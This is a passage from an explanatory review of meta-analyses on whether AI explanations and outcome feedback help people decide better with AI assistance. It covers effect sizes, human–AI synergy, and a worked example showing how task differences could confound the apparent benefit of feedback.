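Four of the 11 comparisons tested feature attributions, with effects of −0.49, −0.09, −0.02 and 0.01, none of them significant. The positive average of 0.07 in 2022 therefore came from other kinds of explanation and is little evidence that attributions help.

Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval of −0.59 to 0.74, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall. If true effects follow a bell curve with the estimated average and spread, explanations would make people less accurate in about 40% of settings, so a hospital or bank cannot assume it will get the average effect.

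Results seem to vary less in the larger 2026 analysis. $I^2$ was 50% for AI with explanations compared with AI alone, but it fell to 15% when Haag removed the five most unusual results. The average effect hardly changed, at 0.10. Most of the experiments are therefore compatible with a similar, very small benefit.

Average accuracy can also hide changes in the kinds of mistakes people make. Carton and colleagues (2020) asked people to identify toxic comments and highlighted the words a model had treated as evidence. According to Schemmer and colleagues, accuracy hardly changed, but people with highlights tended to miss more toxic comments and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones. They may have paid less attention to the text that wasn't highlighted. That change might matter a great deal to a company that runs an online forum.

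### Explanations combined with feedback

Telling people the correct answer after each decision, known as outcome feedback, could help them learn when to believe a model. The best evidence on this comes from a meta-analysis on a different question, which is whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

Suppose a loan officer working alone makes 70 correct decisions out of 100, a model alone makes 80, and the officer with the model's help makes 76. The model has helped the officer, but the bank would get more correct decisions by using the model alone. Researchers use "synergy" to mean the pair's accuracy minus the accuracy of the better of the two alone, which is negative in this case.

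Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.23, with an interval of −0.39 to −0.07). Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to give both less emphasis.

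Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered more. Average synergy was 0.46 when people were better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people alone identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the AI 73%, and together they reached only 69%. The researchers think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI.

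*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analyzed the same 74 papers. Only ten included groups that received outcome feedback. The table shows average synergy with 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| Experiments | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
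| Those with explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Among the experiments with explanations, synergy was 0.60 higher with feedback than without (interval 0 to 0.94). Among those without explanations, Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback made a difference. They suggest that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check how reliable the AI is.

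This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The figure of 0.30 comes from 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback, and only four of the ten papers with feedback tested explanations. The interval for explanations with feedback also includes zero, so it is uncertain whether the combination produces positive synergy at all.

Positive synergy can also occur without the explanations causing it. One of the four papers, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), found that people with explained AI did better than either people or the AI alone. But according to Schemmer and colleagues, people given explanations did no better than people given a confidence score. The reoffending result comes from another of the four, by Alufaisan and colleagues (2021). People who saw only the AI's predictions were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those who also saw explanations. In these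 two papers, feedback was not enough to make explanations useful.

The larger problem is that none of the 74 papers randomly varied feedback. Berger and colleagues compared experiments that included feedback with experiments that did not, but the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Any of these differences could have caused the gap.

A calculation shows how this could happen. Assume that feedback has no effect, and that synergy is always 0.46 when people are better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI is better. Now suppose people are better in 80% of the experiments with feedback but only 20% of those without it. The averages are

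$$0.8(0.46) + 0.2(-0.54) = 0.26$$

$$0.2(0.46) + 0.8(-0.54) = -0.34$$

The difference is 0.60, the same as Berger and colleagues found, even though feedback had no effect in this example. The 80% and 20% are invented, but they show that the choice of task alone could produce a gap this large.

Berger and colleagues checked for such alternatives by repeating the analysis with each of the study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, including whether people or the AI did better alone. The direction of the results stayed the same in all 12 versions, which makes it less likely that any one of those characteristics explains the whole gap. Several of them acting together could still explain it, as could differences that nobody recorded, and four papers are too few to separate many possible causes. Berger and colleagues call the results correlational and ask for experiments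 that vary feedback directly.

In three datasets that recorded each decision in order, people learned to follow a better-performing AI over time only when they had useful information about its performance. This supports the idea that people can learn when to rely on an AI, but it does not show that attributions help them do so.

Even if feedback makes explanations more useful, people may not get enough of it at work. In most of the feedback experiments, participants learned the correct answer after every decision. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a declined applicant would have repaid. Berger and colleagues warn that people learn poorly when feedback is delayed or unreliable.
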